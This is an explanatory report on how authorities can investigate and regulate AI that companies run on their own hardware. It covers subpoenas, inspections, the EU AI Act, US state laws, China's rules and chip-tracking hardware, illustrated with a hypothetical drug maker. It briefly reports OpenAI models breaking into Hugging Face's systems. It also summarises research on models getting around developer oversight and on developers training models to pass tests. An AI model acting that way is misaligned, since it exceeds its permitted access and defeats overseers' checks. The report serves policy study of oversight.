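A provider is normally free to tell a customer that the government has asked for the customer's data. Prosecutors can get a court order forbidding this if they show reason to believe that telling the customer will cause one of five harms, such as danger to someone's safety, flight from prosecution or the destruction of evidence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Supplemental Policy Regarding Applications for Protective Orders* (2022) normally limits each request to a year of secrecy. A supervisor must approve any renewal that would take the total beyond 18 months.

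Courts have recently become stricter about secrecy orders. The social media company X challenged an order that prosecutors in Washington could attach to any subpoena in one investigation for a year. In *In re: Sealed Case* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit held that the order broke the law because it let prosecutors decide whether disclosure would cause harm, which is a court's job. The statute sets no maximum length for a secrecy order, which the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 118-54* criticizes. A bipartisan Senate bill, the *NDO Fairness Act of 2025*, would set new rules.

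These powers mainly help criminal investigators. A civil agency investigating job discrimination could subpoena the drug maker's account details from an AI service, but in practice it would have to ask the drug maker for the prompts.

Even criminal prosecutors should usually ask the company first, according to the Department of Justice's 2017 guidance. The company often has better tools for finding one employee's data, and its lawyers can object to handing over confidential legal advice. The guidance makes exceptions for companies that exist mainly to commit crimes, and for cases where prosecutors can't find anyone at the company they can trust. Self-hosting therefore matters most when investigators have good reason not to warn the company.

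### Subpoenas to the company

Many US agencies can issue subpoenas without going to a judge first. In 2002, the Justice Department counted about 335 such powers in the federal government, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015).

The legal test for these subpoenas comes largely from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Okla. Press Pub. Co. v. Walling*, decided in 1946. A federal official had demanded wage and working-time records from two newspaper companies. They refused, arguing that the official first had to show that the wage law applied to them. The Court disagreed, because an investigation is meant to find that out. An agency can demand records without a pending charge or probable cause, as long as it has legal authority for the inquiry and the demand is relevant and not too broad or vague.

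An agency can't itself punish a company for refusing a subpoena. It has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena, which gives the company a chance to object, but the grounds for objecting are narrow. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court said that agencies may investigate simply to satisfy themselves that a company is obeying the law.

Suppose a rejected applicant complains that the drug maker's ranking model puts older people at a disadvantage. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces the law against age discrimination, and Congress gave it the same subpoena powers that the newspapers had fought. Wherever the model runs, the commission could demand the applications, rankings, prompts and model settings without first proving that the model was biased.

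Employees who run the servers can't refuse to hand over the logs on the ground that the logs would incriminate them. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), Randy Braswell, who controlled two small companies, argued that producing their records would amount to testimony that the records existed, were genuine and were in his possession. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected his claim 5–4, because he held the records on the companies' behalf and companies have no right against self-incrimination. However, prosecutors may not use the fact that an individual handed over the records as evidence against that individual.

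Someone who runs a business without forming a company, or runs a model at home for private purposes, may still be able to use Braswell's argument. An earlier ruling, *Curcio v. United States* (1957), could also matter for AI logs. It allows a company employee who fails to produce a record to refuse to testify about where it went if the answer would incriminate them.

### Inspections and searches

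A subpoena gives a company time to prepare, and possibly to hide or destroy evidence. An unannounced inspector may see more, but the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, protects businesses as well as homes.

In September 1975 a federal safety inspector asked to look around an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm, but it had come up in the agency's selection process. Its president, Ferrol Barlow, refused to let the inspector in without a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld his refusal but made such warrants fairly easy to get. An agency has to show that it chose the business under reasonable standards, but not that a violation is likely. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the company, so inspectors can still arrive unannounced. An AI regulator could presumably inspect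 a random sample of companies that run AI on their own hardware this way if Congress authorised it.

Inspectors can search without a warrant in a few "closely regulated" industries, whose owners can expect less privacy. The Supreme Court applied this exception to car-dismantling yards in *New York v. Burger* (1987). The regulations were fairly new, but the Court treated the yards as a new branch of the junk trade, which New York had regulated for many years. Even in these industries, an inspection scheme must serve a substantial public interest, need warrantless inspections to work, and limit when and how inspectors use their power.

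The *Patel* decision makes it harder to rely on *Burger* for surprise inspections of AI. Los Angeles required hotels to record details of their guests, keep them for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. A hotelier who refused risked six months in jail. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four because hoteliers had no chance to have a neutral official review the demand before they faced a penalty. The Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor, guns, mining and car dismantling. It held that hotels didn't qualify, because running one poses no "clear and significant risk to the public welfare" and being subject to rules that apply to most businesses wasn't enough.

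Using a language model in a personnel department looks more like running a hotel than a mine, so courts probably wouldn't treat it as closely regulated. A legislature might have a better case for allowing inspections without a warrant at facilities that design dangerous biological agents. It could also build on existing regulation, as in *Burger*. A federal appeals court held in 1981 that drug manufacturing is closely regulated, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already inspects drug factories. Its inspectors could probably examine records of a model that helps control tablet quality. But the inspection law excludes most personnel data and pricing data, so they would have no right to examine the ranking of job applicants and little reason to examine the purchasing agents.

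Los Angeles had argued that hoteliers would falsify their registers if police had to wait. The Court replied that this objection applies to any record, and that police could guard a register until a hearing. A server is harder to guard, because an administrator may be able to delete files from home. Officers would have to disconnect or seize the machine, which could stop both the drug maker's research and its purchasing.

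If investigators suspect a crime, they can seek an ordinary search warrant. They must show probable cause, but they can then enter without warning and copy the servers.

### What European authorities can demand

The EU's AI Act divides these powers between the European Commission and national market surveillance authorities, the same kind of body that checks whether toys or machines are safe. According to the law firm CMS, the Act extends the EU's general market surveillance regulation to AI. This includes deployers, companies that only use AI, so an authority could use these powers against them too. Authorities can demand documents, enter business premises and carry out unannounced inspections, although national law may require them to get a court's permission first.

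Article 74 of the EU AI Act gives authorities additional powers over high-risk systems, which include much of the software that ranks job applicants. Authorities get full access to the provider's documentation and to the data used to train and test the system. They can also exercise some powers remotely, according to the European Commission's official guide, *Article 74*.

Source code has more protection. Under the text of the Act that the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, authorities must give reasons for requesting it and must need it to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. They must also have exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. For a language model, the code may not be worth requesting, since the model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights and prompts.

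Logs are often more useful, and Article 21 lets authorities demand them from the provider if the provider controls them. If a vendor sold the ranking system to a company that runs it on its own servers, the vendor may have no logs. The authority would then have to use its general powers to get them from the company.

Authorities can't yet make much use of most of their high-risk powers, because few of the high-risk requirements apply. Article 74 has applied since August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed the requirements for systems such as hiring software until 2 December 2027. The requirements for AI in products that already have their own safety rules will start on 2 August 2028. Authorities can already investigate practices that the Act bans.

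Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can already order a company to provide information, demand access to the personal data it holds and, following national procedures, enter its premises and examine its equipment. If the drug maker were in Germany, a rejected applicant's complaint could lead to such an investigation.

The Commission oversees general-purpose models and has been able to use its powers over their developers since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can require a developer to supply documents and other information. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself, either to investigate systemic risks or, if the information supplied isn't enough, to judge whether the developer is obeying the Act. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover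 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers could reveal how a developer trained and tested a model, but not what a customer did with a downloaded copy. A national authority might still find the information useful. The Act's original text, which SpringLex (2024) reproduces, lets an authority ask the Commission's AI Office for help if it can't get the information it needs about the model inside a high-risk system. The AI Office must send any information it considers relevant within 30 days.

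### Investigating the drug maker by both routes

Suppose a chemist tells US prosecutors that managers at a drug maker used AI to invent laboratory results for a drug application. The prompts could show who asked for the false results and when. The table compares the investigation when the company uses an online service on OpenAI's default terms and when it runs the model on its own servers.

| Step | Online service | Own servers |
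|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the company uses AI | Subpoena the service for account and payment details | Rely on the chemist, or get the invoice from the server's seller |
| Preserve the prompts | Send the service a preservation request | Tell the company to preserve them, or seize the servers |
| Get the prompts | Serve a warrant on the service | Subpoena the company, or search its premises with a warrant |
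| Keep the investigation secret | Ask a court to silence the service | Possible only until the subpoena or search |
| Prompts likely to be missing | Those more than 30 days old | Those the company didn't log or has deleted |

If the company used an online service, prosecutors could read its recent prompts without alerting the managers, then interview witnesses before the managers could agree on a story. If the company used its own servers, prosecutors could still surprise the managers with a search, but only once, and they would need probable cause first. The chemist's account might be enough for that, but an anonymous tip might not. Without probable cause, prosecutors could quietly collect evidence from former employees and suppliers, or send the company a subpoena, which would reveal the investigation.

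Prosecutors would also lose a custodian with little reason to protect the managers. An AI service has many other customers, and the law shields it from lawsuits when it complies with a valid order. The employee who looks after the drug maker's servers may work for one of the suspects. The Department of Justice suggests that knowing a provider has a backup may deter people from destroying evidence. If a company hosts everything itself, no provider has that backup.

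Criminal law provides some deterrence against destroying evidence. Anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation can face up to 20 years in prison, even if the investigation hasn't begun. A junior employee told to delete records may refuse for fear of prison. Deletion also leaves traces, and copies may survive in backups or on laptops.

None of this helps if the company never kept the prompts. A subpoena can only compel a company to hand over logs that exist, and a company that switched off logging years earlier for ordinary reasons hasn't destroyed evidence. The investigation would then depend on witnesses, laboratory notebooks and the data in the drug application, unless another law had required the company to keep records.

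Self-hosting doesn't always leave fewer records. A careful company may keep its own logs for years, while an online service with zero retention may have no prompts. But prosecutors can roughly predict what an online service will have on its default terms, whereas they have to ask or search to find out what the drug maker has.

Self-hosting might also help authorities. The drug maker has the exact model it used and the fine-tuning data, while an online service may have changed or withdrawn the model by the time a case begins. In the age-discrimination case, investigators could run the same applications through the model again and change only the applicants' ages. They would have to repeat the test many times because a language model's answers can vary between runs. The results would show how the model tends to rank people, even if nobody had kept the original rankings.

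### How much should inspectors be able to see?

The drug maker's logs may contain the structures of unpatented compounds, applicants' medical histories and questions that staff asked before consulting a lawyer. An investigator who copied the whole server to examine one suspicious ranking would also get all of this. Wage records, like those in the newspaper case, reveal much less.

In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) ask who would carry out proposed government checks on how companies use AI chips, how officials would keep the information secure and whether the checks would expose private data or trade secrets. They expect companies to resist, as Apple did in 2016 when the FBI demanded its help to open a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI paid someone else to break into the phone, so the courts never decided whether the government could force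 Apple to help. Bernabei and colleagues recommend collecting only a narrow set of facts, such as whether a company's training exceeded a threshold. That might work for a limit on training, but it wouldn't help an investigator who needs to know why a model rejected an applicant.

Privacy is also a reason to ask the company rather than secretly ask its provider. A company that doesn't know about a demand can't object that it is too broad or that some of the material is confidential legal advice. The drug maker regains the chance to object by hosting the model itself, though the people named in its logs may still be unable to object.

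Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to refuse a specific demand. The FDA already receives confidential formulas and manufacturing methods from drug companies, and US officials who leak trade secrets can go to prison. The AI Act requires authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential. A court can limit a subpoena to one department's records from a few months, or have a neutral expert remove irrelevant material before investigators see the rest.

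The case for limits is much stronger if officials have a general right to read every prompt on demand. Most of the people in the logs would be under no suspicion, and officials could use such a right to harass a company, which was one of the Supreme Court's worries about hotel registers. But investigators who may ask only for specific records need some idea of what to ask for. With no provider monitoring use, that information will often have to come from inside the company. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's*, employees remain free to report what they see at work, and the government may use what they report.

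## Which AI laws cover systems a company runs only for itself?

Investigators can get only the records that the drug maker kept. An AI law might require the company to keep records, but many AI laws apply only when a company sells AI or offers it to the public, and the drug maker does neither. Whether a law covers in-house AI depends mainly on which event triggers its duties.

| Law | Main trigger | Does it cover in-house AI? |
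|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on AI systems | Selling a system or putting it to use | Yes |
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Placing a model on the EU market | Disputed |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Developing a very large model | Partly, for large developers |
| Colorado's AI law | Using AI in an important decision about a person | Yes |
| China's 2023 generative AI measures | Offering a service to the public | No |

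The first two rows reflect the distinction in EU law between general-purpose models and AI systems. A general-purpose model, such as Kimi K3, can do many different tasks. An AI system is the tool someone builds around a model by adding an interface, instructions and connections to other software.

### Own use counts in the EU

The AI Act places most of its duties on the provider. A company is the provider of an AI system if it develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and then sells it or "puts it into service" under its own name. Putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union", according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so a company can be a provider even if it has no customers.

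If the drug maker is in Germany, it is probably both the provider and the deployer of its ranking software, because it built the software itself around an open-weight model. If it had bought the software from a vendor and installed it on its own server, the vendor would be the provider and the drug maker only the deployer.

Under Article 25 of the Act, a company also takes over the provider's duties if it changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that the system becomes high-risk. The company doesn't have to train anything. Setting up a general chatbot to rank job applicants might be enough.

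The Act also covers foreign companies if someone uses their system's output in the EU. It would therefore cover the Japanese recruitment company that ranks German applicants with an AI system running on a satellite.

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains that these include safety components in certain regulated products, as well as systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as employment and credit scoring. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines with examples from recruitment, which Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) summarises. Under the draft, a tool that ranks candidates is high-risk if its scores are the main input to the decision. A tool that writes job descriptions may not be high-risk if a human chooses the qualifications, but it is high-risk if it chooses them itself.

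The Act makes an exception for systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision. Having a manager approve each ranking probably wouldn't qualify the drug maker's system for this exception. The draft guidelines treat a specific recommendation or evaluation as more than preparation, and the exception never applies to a system that profiles people, for instance by predicting their performance.

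Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test the system, document it and design it to record events automatically. They must also register most systems for the listed uses in an EU database. Through registration, authorities would learn about the drug maker's ranking system, which they might not otherwise discover. However, providers of hiring systems assess their own compliance without an outside body, so authorities would depend on the drug maker to recognise that its system was high-risk and register it.

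### What deployers must do

Article 26 sets the duties of a company that uses a high-risk system. The main ones for the drug maker are:

- It must put competent people with real authority in charge of overseeing the system.
- It must monitor the system. If the company has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the authorities.
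- It must tell workers and their representatives before it uses the system on them.
- It must tell job applicants that the system helps make decisions about them.
- It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them, unless other law provides otherwise.

A company that hosts a system itself usually controls all its logs, so self-hosting doesn't weaken the duty to keep them for six months, which is much longer than OpenAI's 30-day default. But the Act requires logs of events that help identify risks and monitor the system, and it doesn't clearly require a copy of every prompt and answer. A compliant log might show when the system ran and which version it used, but not why it ranked a 58-year-old chemist below a 30-year-old.

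Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. This duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It wouldn't apply to the drug maker's recruitment.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards were late and many national authorities weren't ready. Many articles from 2026 still give August 2026 as the start.

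The drug maker may be able to avoid the duties for much longer. A system already in service on the start date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the company starts using its ranking system before December 2027 and leaves it unchanged, it could keep using it without having to follow the six-month log rule. Self-hosting makes this easier because the company can keep the same model indefinitely. The regulation doesn't specify whether replacing the weights counts as a significant design change, but it would be hard to argue that switching to a new model doesn't.

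Some parts of the Act already apply to in-house AI. Companies may not use AI to recognise employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. They must also take steps to improve their staff's understanding of AI, though the July 2026 amendment clarified that they don't have to guarantee a particular level.

### Exemptions for research and open-source AI

The Act exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. The drug maker's model probably doesn't qualify, because the company also uses it to rank applicants and place orders. A separate system that the company built only for its chemists would be more likely to qualify. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system enters service, but this exclusion ends once staff start using the system for real work.

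The Act also exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, except for high-risk or prohibited uses and systems subject to its transparency rules. The drug maker therefore can't avoid the rules on hiring by using open-source software.

Developers of open-source general-purpose models get a different exemption. They don't have to supply technical documentation to regulators or to companies that build on the model, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, as Uuk (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose a systemic risk. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* lists the conditions, which include publishing the weights and making no money from the model. Many open-weight licences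 restrict commercial use, so they probably wouldn't qualify.

This exemption could make compliance harder for a self-hosting company, because the provider of a high-risk system has to document how the system works. Article 25 helps somewhat by requiring a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and assistance it will give. This requirement covers general-purpose models even if they are open-source. It is less clear how the rule would work for the drug maker, which downloaded its model and may never have dealt with the developer.

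### When fine-tuning creates new duties

A company that modifies a general-purpose model can also become the provider of that model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

If the company doesn't know how much compute the developer used, the limit is a third of 10^25 operations for models with the most advanced capabilities and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. On the assumptions used earlier, the drug maker's 16 chips would take about 20 years to reach the higher limit. They could reach the lower one in about ten weeks, but few companies would spend that long fine-tuning a small model.

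The Commission expects that few companies exceed these limits now but that more will in future. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that a company that exceeds them must document only its own changes.

The compute test matters only for the rules on models. Even if the drug maker fine-tunes a model for an afternoon and stays far below the limit, it can still be the provider of a high-risk system because of what it uses the model for.

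### Are developers' unreleased models covered?

The EU AI Act is least clear about leading developers that use a general-purpose model only internally. Article 2 covers companies that sell AI systems or put them into service, but it mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, notes that a developer could use this wording to argue that internal use alone triggers none of the Act's duties for these models.

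Apollo's Matteo Pistillo makes the case that the Act does apply. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, offers four readings of Article 2 that would cover internal deployment and tests them against possible objections. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, draw on this work for an argument in three steps:

1. Staff rarely use a bare model. The developer normally connects it to tools, code and an interface, which makes it part of an AI system.
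2. The developer puts that system into service for its own use.
3. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

But Recital 97 also exempts a developer from the duties for models if it uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines follow the same approach. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, their examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Bird & Bird criticises the guidelines for quoting the recital's rule about built-in models without explaining its limits.

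An unreleased model seems to be covered if it runs part of a service that customers pay for, but probably isn't if it only summarises staff meetings. The hardest case is a model that helps researchers develop its successor. The developer could argue that it isn't yet using the model to provide a product, and a regulator could reply that the next product depends on the model.

The research exemption probably wouldn't help the developer. Kwon and Casper, again following Pistillo, think it is meant for systems built specifically for science, such as models that researchers train to study safety problems, not for AI that speeds up the development of commercial models.

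Geography may matter more than either exemption. A company puts a system into service for its own use only if the use is in the EU, so a developer that limited an unreleased model to its San Francisco offices could argue that it had not put the model into service. The regulator might answer that Europeans use the model's output, for instance if the model wrote code for a product sold in Europe.

Pistillo's reading seems better when a developer's staff use the model in Europe, but it relies heavily on a recital. A recital can help interpret the law but can't create a duty by itself. The European Commission says its guidelines aren't legally binding either, though it will follow them in enforcement. Kwon and Casper agree with Pistillo, but this adds little independent support because they rely on Pistillo's memo for much of their reading of the Act.

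The question became more urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI later reported that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), published by Lawfare in September, argues that unreleased models may fall under the Act and that companies can't assume they are exempt. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident but may not require developers to report future ones.

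If the Act applies, the Commission's AI Office would supervise a developer that uses a system built on its own model. National authorities would generally supervise companies such as the drug maker, which use systems built on someone else's model.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, mention internal use. Both cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of their requirements for internal use apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's law is due to take effect in January 2027.

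A developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a new model available to others, but not when it only uses the model internally. Kwon and Casper identify several other duties that do cover internal use. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must review these assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company and send the state a confidential summary of them every quarter.

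The laws differ in how they would help a regulator learn about problems:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers must register | No | Yes, and renew every two years |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who handle critical safety risks | None comparable |

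Neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to how many staff use a model, how long they use it or how much the company relies on it. A developer that wanted to delay the required review could argue that its use was still experimental.

Legislators almost certainly did not have companies like the drug maker in mind, but fine-tuning creates some doubt about whether SB 53 covers it. The law counts both the original training and later modifications towards its 10^26 threshold, so if the drug maker fine-tuned a model already above the threshold, someone might argue that it had become a developer of a covered model. It would still avoid the quarterly reports if its revenue was below $500 million, which is possible but not certain for a drug company with 2,000 staff.

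### Colorado and the question of a federal override

Colorado's law, passed in 2024, covers AI that plays a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. It applies whether a company bought the system, rented it or built it for itself. The original text required companies using such systems to assess the systems' impact every year, notify the people affected and give those they reject a chance to appeal, with human review where feasible.

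Legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, then reportedly replaced it in May with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The replacement also applies to companies that use AI in decisions about people, so it would cover a ranking system on the drug maker's own server if it materially influenced whom the company hired.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and no general federal override appears to be in force. Congress could still pass one, and courts could strike down particular state laws.

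### China's exclusion for in-house AI

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, regulate services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. For example, they require providers to use lawful training data and deal with illegal content.

Article 2 excludes companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI but don't offer it to the public in China. If the drug maker had an office in Shanghai, the measures wouldn't apply to staff there using the model for all three purposes. The measures would apply if the company put the same model on its website to answer patients' questions.

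The exclusion doesn't exempt the company from other Chinese laws. The Personal Information Protection Law requires automated decisions about people to be transparent and fair. Companies must also assess the impact of these decisions beforehand and keep a record for at least three years. If the company ranks applicants in Shanghai, it would therefore still have a record that Chinese authorities could ask for.

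### Gaps in the rules for leading developers

Kwon and Casper compare how four sets of rules treat developers that use their own models internally: the EU AI Act with its Code of Practice, SB 53, the RAISE Act, and a US Senate bill called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers can voluntarily follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU Act. Kwon and Casper identify three gaps.

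Unclear scope is a gap in the Senate bill as well as in the EU and state laws. The bill would ban developers that don't cooperate from deploying their models, but it defines deployment as giving someone outside the company access to a model. The ban would therefore have no effect on a model used only inside the company.

The rules are also written for models that change in distinct steps, as commercial products do, but a company can alter an internal model every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that the developer assesses in January and then fine-tunes and connects to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be much more capable, but the developer would have had no duty to report any of the changes if it judged each one to be minor. The next quarterly summary might mention the changes but wouldn't include the test results. The EU Code of Practice requires a new assessment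 after a material change, which suits such models better, but the developer decides what is material.

Regulators also don't know which internal models exist. The Senate bill would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights, but officials would first need to know whom to ask. New York's register would identify developers, but not their models. Under the EU Code, developers must give regulators a detailed report only when they place a model on the market. For an internal model, regulators would mainly get a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of any serious incidents.

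The paper weighs several remedies without choosing between them:

| Remedy | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Base duties on what a system does, such as controlling sensitive infrastructure | Targets the riskiest uses | Regulators must rely on the company's description |
| Base duties on the total compute used to run a model | Harder to evade | May miss dangerous uses and catch harmless ones |
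| Require a new assessment when abilities or uses change | Keeps up with the model | Developers may train models to pass the tests |
| Require continuous records and allow inspections | Doesn't depend on a release date | Costly, and needs expert inspectors |
| Require confidential reports with the underlying test data | Lets regulators check a company's claims | Needs secure facilities and skilled staff |
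| Impose fines or block releases | Gives companies a reason to comply | Works only if someone detects the violation |

The second remedy would be harder to apply than it appears in the table. A company that runs a model on its own hardware also measures the compute, so regulators would need some way to check its figures. The last remedy depends on detection, so Kwon and Casper consider protection for whistleblowers essential.

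Their paper analyses legal texts as they stood in January 2026. It identifies ways a developer could escape oversight but doesn't show that any developer has used them. It also defines internal deployment as use by the organisation that developed the model, so most of its proposals wouldn't affect companies that run someone else's open-weight model.

### The drug maker's three uses

The table below shows how the AI laws would treat the drug maker's three uses if it had offices in Germany, California, New York, Colorado and Shanghai. It leaves out the small chance that the company's fine-tuning brings it under SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

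| Use | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Colorado | China's 2023 measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Not high-risk | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Ranking applicants | High-risk, with duties from December 2027 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Placing orders | Not high-risk, but some agents must identify themselves | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Ranking job applicants is the most heavily regulated use because it affects people's access to work. In Germany, the drug maker would have the duties of both a provider and a deployer, unless its system was in service by December 2027 and its design didn't change significantly afterward. In Colorado, it would have to tell applicants that it used AI.

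AI laws place few demands on the chemists' research, although self-hosting removes more outside control from it than from any other use. A chemist's question about a nerve agent doesn't make a system high-risk under the EU Act, and no AI law in the table requires the drug maker to log the question.

The purchasing agents would be almost unregulated if they only filled in forms on suppliers' websites. If they also exchanged e-mails with suppliers' sales staff, the EU's transparency rules, which took effect in August 2026, could apply. Providers must ensure that AI systems dealing directly with people disclose that they are AI, unless this is obvious. According to Mayer Brown, the Commission's guidelines also require an agent to disclose whom it is acting for, and to do so by default wherever it is reasonably likely to deal with people. Because the drug maker built the agents for its own use,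 it would probably be the provider and have to add this disclosure itself.

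## Can chips be made to report or enforce rules after they are sold?

The AI laws that cover the drug maker's ranking system rely on the company to recognise its duties and keep its own records. Some researchers want the hardware to supply part of the evidence instead. They propose adding functions to AI chips, or using ones that some chips already have, so that an authority can track a chip after its sale and perhaps slow it down or stop it.

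Most of these ideas grew out of export controls. Their designers wanted to detect chips smuggled to China, which is a different problem from a company misusing a model in its own building.

### A register of chips and owners

The simplest proposal is a register. The manufacturer gives each advanced chip a unique number and records it with the name of the first buyer. Every later owner reports when it sells, moves or scraps the chip, and inspectors visit a sample of sites to check that the listed chips are there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares this to how inspectors account for nuclear material. A chip register is easier to set up than a register of ordinary goods because fewer than two dozen factories could make these chips in 2023.

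Keeping the register accurate after the first sale is harder. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server builders or distributors, who supply many small resellers around the world. US export officials have records of how many chips a foreign company has received, but not of how many it still has.

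Owners can also deceive inspectors. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected to the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the smugglers replaced the missing servers with dummies with copied labels and serial numbers, and one of the men posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the machines work.

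If the United States had a domestic register, officials would know that the drug maker owned 16 AI chips, which they now have no regular way to learn. They could then ask what the chips were for. The register itself would not contain any information about the model or its uses.

### Working out where a chip is

Officials could check a chip's location without a visit by measuring how fast it answers a message. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the basic method:

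1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip an unpredictable number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has, and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
4. Other landmark servers do the same, and the results together narrow down the chip's location.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. The reply time therefore sets a maximum distance:

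distance ≤ 300 km × (reply time − computing time) ÷ 2

Both times are in milliseconds, and dividing by two accounts for the return trip. Suppose a company says its chip is in Malaysia, and a server in Singapore gets a reply after 7 milliseconds, including the 1 millisecond the chip took to compute the signature. The chip must be within 900 kilometres of Singapore, so it can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away.

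A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy or the cable may take a detour. An owner can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. The method can often distinguish countries that are far apart, but it couldn't reliably tell a chip in Singapore from one just across the Malaysian border.

Avellar and Grunewald rate these checks as highly effective and not invasive, and think the government could introduce them in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives two to four years. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. But the checks work only when a chip is switched on and connected, so they would miss chips in transit, in a warehouse, or in servers that a company keeps off the internet for security.

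The method also depends on the key staying secret. If smugglers extracted it, they could take the real chip to China and leave a decoy in Malaysia to answer the messages. Tee and Happel (2026) warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia didn't design its key storage to withstand advanced physical attacks, such as probing the chip with an ion beam.

Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences. In their test, parts of a chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed differs from chip to chip. The landmark server that runs the test changes the conditions each time, so a smuggler can't replay an old answer. Tee and Happel tested 24 Nvidia H200 chips and identified the right one 98.8% of the time from a single run, and every time when they used the better of two runs.

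The race takes about 2.9 seconds, which is a serious problem for measuring distance. A smuggler who made it run 1% faster, for instance by overclocking the chip, would save 29 milliseconds, enough time for a signal to travel to a place more than 4,000 kilometres farther away and back. Tee and Happel recognise the general danger and say the method needs more work before anyone relies on it.

For an American drug maker, a location check would mostly confirm what the delivery address already shows.

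### Proving what a chip is running

Attestation could reveal more. Nvidia offers it as part of Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring data-centre chips. As Nvidia describes the process, a program on the server collects measurements of the chip's firmware (its built-in software) and settings. The chip signs them, and Nvidia's verification service compares them with the expected values. The customer can check the result, a pass or a fail, daily or on demand.

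A pass means the chip is genuine and nobody has tampered with its firmware, but it doesn't identify the AI model running on the chip. The drug maker's chips could pass every day while a chemist used them to ask about nerve agents. In fact, Fleet Intelligence couldn't run this check on H100s, because it offers attestation only for Nvidia's two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

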